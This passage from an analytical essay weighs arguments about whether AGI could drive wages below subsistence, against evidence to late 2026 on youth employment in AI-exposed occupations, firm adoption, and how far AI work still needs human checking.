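Matthew Barnett (2025) is much more pessimistic about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages, but he treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of labour. In standard growth models, each extra worker adds less to output if the amount of machinery and land stays the same, and the wage equals what the last worker adds.

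A common textbook version, in which owners of capital receive a third of income, makes the wage proportional to

T × (K / L)^(1/3)

where T is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital and L is the number of workers, human or artificial. If L rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls to a tenth of what it was. But if capital also rises a thousandfold, the wage doesn't fall at all, and a tenfold improvement in technology would also make up the loss. Barnett's answer on technology is that innovation must run into limits eventually.

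Wages can stay low, then, only if something useful, such as land, is in fixed supply. Barnett's and Restrepo's conclusions also differ on this point. Restrepo's workers can withdraw to a zone without AGI only if they can still get the land and energy they need there. He accepts that his proof fails if they must outbid AGI companies for those resources, though he thinks AGI would also expand the supply. Whether wages fall below subsistence could depend less on AI's capabilities than on the price of farmland compared with what a data centre could earn on the same site.

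Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, prefers to model AI as capital rather than labour. He sees it as a tool that makes people more productive, and more capital per worker has historically meant higher wages. Power looms replaced weavers and electric street lights replaced lamplighters, yet wages rose. Crawford also doubts that AI will replace all labour at once. He expects call-centre work to disappear soon, human doctors to remain for quite some time, and many other people to move up to managing teams of AI agents.

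This is close to Evans's view and quite plausible as an account of the next several years. It is weaker as an objection to Barnett, because what matters is whether the machine needs a person to work with it, whatever economists call it. A loom raises the value of weavers' time only if it needs a weaver to mind it. Crawford himself goes on to describe a fully automated economy in which people act as a board of directors and work only if they enjoy it, and he says wages might not matter much by then.

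He also asks who would buy the products if nobody earned wages. Korinek and Juelfs answer that people can spend income from capital, land or government benefits, and that companies can buy from one another to build more machines. An economy in which most people had no money would be terrible, but nothing in economics rules it out.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in presenting automation as good news. The distinction between wages and income is still important, and Crawford thought Barnett's original article was misleading because it left this until the end. A fall in wages becomes a disaster for people who own no assets and get no government support.

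### Work that customers want a person to do

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Phil Trammell and Alex Imas, a University of Chicago professor and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gives this "relational sector" as the first candidate for what would stay scarce. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports a similar argument from Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery: people would still prefer things made by other people, even if AI could do every job. One reason, Thompson writes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, is that an AI system gives each user a different answer, so it can't provide the shared reading that a community forms around.

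Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges among their examples. They think these jobs depend on customers being able to tell a person from a machine, still preferring the person when the machine is better, and having enough money to pay. Chess is good evidence that such a preference can last, since audiences still follow human players even though none can beat the best computers. Restrepo is more sceptical about medicine. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

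Money is the harder problem. Byrnes pointed out to one of his readers that people who can only sell to other people will gradually lose their wealth as they spend it on goods that AI produces. They need some other income, from investments or the state, to keep the human part of the economy going. If they have it, they don't depend on wages to survive. Demand for human company and human skill could therefore keep many people busy and spread income around, but only if some people already have income from investments or the state.

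### Whether the argument is circular

Evans's charge of circularity doesn't apply to Restrepo or Barnett, who ask what would happen to wages if AGI arrived. They assume much the same kind of AGI but reach different conclusions about wages, so those conclusions can't simply restate the premise. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about land, which have nothing to do with how anyone defines AGI.

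Evans's division between AGI and just another wave of automation may also be too simple. In Korinek's simulation, wages collapse while people still do a fifth of the tasks. In the example of the morning switch, wages collapse even though a person remains essential. A machine well short of AGI could break the historical pattern if the remaining work needs too few people.

### Where the two sides part

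Neither side believes in a fixed amount of work. They disagree first about whether machines will continue to require human workers, and how many. Workers' pay depends heavily on the answer. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030 and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, but workers move into other occupations, where pay grows faster than it otherwise would. In Restrepo's long run, workers can also change occupations, but the cost of computing power limits their pay in all of them.

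They also disagree about how soon people's advantage could end, which Evans declines to estimate. For someone who expects AGI within a few years, waiting for employment figures to show a change would leave very little time to prepare, especially if wages rise before they fall.

The third disagreement is about how fast companies will adopt what AI can do. In Restrepo's most abrupt scenario, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Evans would say that no large company behaves like that, and the 18-month purchasing cycles he cites are a fair objection. But he is describing established companies that buy software. AGI as Byrnes defines it could also found and run new companies, which would have no old departments to reorganise. These companies would still need time to get customers, licences and perhaps robots, but they could use AI without waiting for established companies to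 buy it.

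## What the evidence to late 2026 shows on the disputed points

Neither Evans's argument nor the expectation of transformative AI implied mass unemployment by 2026. Evans expected some occupations to shrink and others to grow. In most models where wages collapse, machines can do nearly all work, and nobody has built such machines yet. But some people in the AI industry did predict large job losses soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

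Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei has since wavered. In May 2026 Amodei used the Jevons paradox himself, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and they produce ten times as much. A month later he warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

### Employment since ChatGPT

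Total employment in the United States has held up. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a level that the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. In September Noah Smith pointed out on his blog, Noahpinion, that the share of people of prime working age with jobs was close to its record, even though tariffs and the Iran war should have pushed it down. Hiring is weak, however, at about 50,000 jobs a month according to Lichtenberg's November article, *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (2026).

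Healthy total employment could still hide losses in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where a language model could speed up the largest share of tasks. The best data on this come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

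Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Firms hired fewer young workers but did not dismiss them faster. The drop in hiring was mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Base pay hardly changed, so there is no sign yet of the falling wages that Korinek and Juelfs worry about, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

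Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and their critics have suggested several other causes. One is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, discussed in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Another is remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. The table shows how the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when the comparison allows for differences between occupations in factors like these.

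| Difference between occupations allowed for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for education halves it, and after all three adjustments the remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But it isn't clear whether one should adjust for education. Education is a rival explanation if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills. But if AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI causes the gap, and adjusting for it hides a real effect.

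The sample is also a problem, because between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large national survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks fairly reliable for office work but much less so for the whole economy.

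People already in exposed jobs have mostly kept them, while newcomers have had trouble getting in. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, who fared worse than the young women who came after them. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss among young workers, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample was still about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022.

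Studies of unemployment have reached different conclusions. In March 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of workers whose tasks people most often automate with its Claude models and workers whose tasks hardly appear in its data. Using the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, Anthropic found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession but could have missed a smaller rise. Anthropic also found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI, a result only just statistically significant. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, repeated the unemployment comparison with newer data in July and again found no relative rise.

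In November, however, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing their jobs any faster. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do and Anthropic ranks them by what people use Claude for. Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) also found the largest fall in job-finding among exposed workers with stable careers. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

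Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among this year's graduates in June, July and August compared with the same months in earlier years. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate still had not risen significantly. These results suggest that AI is not shutting young people out of work altogether. Some graduates who would once have become programmers may have taken other work, which would fit both these findings and the payroll data. That would be the kind of adjustment Evans describes, though neither study shows whether the other work is as good.

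SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

Three per cent of 1,250 is only about 38 people, but the same share of the roughly 160 million Americans in work would mean nearly five million lost jobs. The Economist, in a report that Smith quotes, counted about 200,000 lay-offs attributed to AI since mid-2023. Some workers probably blame AI for dismissals that had other causes, and some employers probably don't mention AI when it was the cause. The survey also misses jobs that employers never advertised, which is where the payroll data suggest most of the change has happened.

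Employers are attributing more job cuts to AI. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,714 such cuts in the first five months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Live in the Future's *Labor & AI*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, among others, thinks AI is a convenient excuse for companies that wanted to shrink anyway.

The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs, which can be set against the lay-offs. Many of these jobs come from building data centres. Five industries involved in that work, such as electrical contracting, have added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends would suggest. The construction jobs depend on companies continuing to build, and they are weak evidence of how many people the finished data centres will need.

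Smith's better evidence for new work comes from a Census Bureau survey of firms. Most firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, but among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Smith also cites Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, who found that companies that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners. But growth may lead a company both to buy more AI and to hire more people, so this finding does not show that AI led to the hiring.

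### Adoption inside firms

Evans's prediction that the effects on the workplace would take "years, not weeks" has held up for nearly three and a half years. It was not a very risky prediction, and we can infer little from it about how quickly firms would adopt far more capable systems.

Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers have. Close to half of American workers used AI by 2025, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. But only about a fifth of American firms used it in their business by mid-2026, according to a figure from McCrory in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figures are not directly comparable, since a corner shop and a bank count equally in a share of firms, but the difference is what Evans would expect.

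Even in the occupations that use AI most, people use it for far fewer tasks than they could. Anthropic used an estimate that a language model could at least double the speed of 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. It found that people were using Claude at work for 33% of the tasks, after giving less weight to uses where Claude only assisted. A model could also help pharmacies authorise repeat prescriptions, for example, but Anthropic saw no sign of anyone using Claude for this. True use is higher than 33% because that figure leaves out other companies' models, and the true potential is probably higher than 94% because that estimate is based on a judgement of what models could do in early 2023.

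Firms that use AI most often add it to existing jobs. In the Census Bureau survey, 44% of them said it supplemented work that an employee already did, while only 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do and 11% said it introduced a task that nobody had been doing. Displacement and reinstatement were therefore about equally common among these firms, but the survey doesn't show how many hours of work each task involved.

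Anthropic is an example of much faster adoption. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff were producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts per person. Junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

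Anthropic builds the technology and has unusually enthusiastic staff, so other companies may take much longer to reach the same point. It is also an example of the new companies that Evans leaves out of his account of slow purchasing.

Slow adoption doesn't necessarily give workers time to adjust, either. A company may take 18 months to buy software, but it can stop recruiting graduates immediately because of what it expects AI to do. Axios reported that in January 2026 the Federal Reserve's regional contacts mostly described AI's effect on employment as limited, but one IT services firm had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead.

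### Whether the machine still needs a person

Evans's original argument for keeping a person to check AI output has weakened since 2023. By late 2026, leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they are no longer much like an intern whose every paragraph needs checking.

Language models still get things wrong, and some often guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

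These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would get about six wrong. An employer wouldn't know which six, so somebody might have to check all 100 answers. But the 4% for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of guessing, so guessing is a poor reason to expect people to stay in work for long.

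Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a more direct measure of how much it still needs people. AI was writing most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This strongly supports "you need the person" at a company with both the motive and the ability to automate. However, the figure doesn't measure how much human work each change needed, because an engineer who spent a week on a change and one who spent two minutes approving it would both count.

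At Anthropic, human attention has become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. So employees build tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers emphasise judgement more and technical expertise less. For now this makes people with good judgement more valuable, but it also gives companies a strong reason to automate the checking.

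Radiology is the best-known case of a job that has survived the automation of its tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that the United States is short of radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also compare the scan with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the report. The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that the tasks in a job often can't be separated. Their argument is close to Evans's distinction between a task and a job, but it also gives a reason why employers can't simply remove the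 automated part.

McCrory makes a similar case from Anthropic's usage data. No occupation in the O*NET database has all its tasks handled by Claude. People who know a subject well also get better results from Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Discovering the principles of electricity was only the start of its spread, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He still compares AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution and expects jobs to change radically.

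Evans makes an exception for a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, though he says he isn't losing sleep over it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks such a break is close. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors expected that AI would become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast for replacing AI researchers had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

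The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, but Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own. The forecast also moved by more than a year in one update, so it is not a very stable guide, although it moved because AI was progressing quickly. Still, Evans offers no competing estimate, and "not yet" is a risky answer to forecasters who say next year.

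Narayanan and the AI Futures Project could both be right. A laboratory could build a system in 2027 that replaces its own researchers, and hospitals and law firms could take another decade to reorganise around it. Today's graduates would still face a shrinking need for their work mid-career.

Steady employment is good evidence for what Evans says about AI so far. It is also evidence against the view that a high exposure score means rapid job losses, and it makes the early end of Amodei's range look wrong, though that range runs until 2030. It doesn't show what would happen if a machine could do everything people do, because no such machine has been on the market. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who thinks it will never arrive could both have predicted 4.2% unemployment in June 2026, so that figure isn't evidence for either view over the other.

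McCrory said in July that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, so his forecast and the AI Futures Project's can both be checked in 2027. Other evidence may change before employment does. If the share of code changes at Google DeepMind that need a person fell from 88% to 20%, the claim that "you need the person" would look much weaker, even if nobody there had lost a job.
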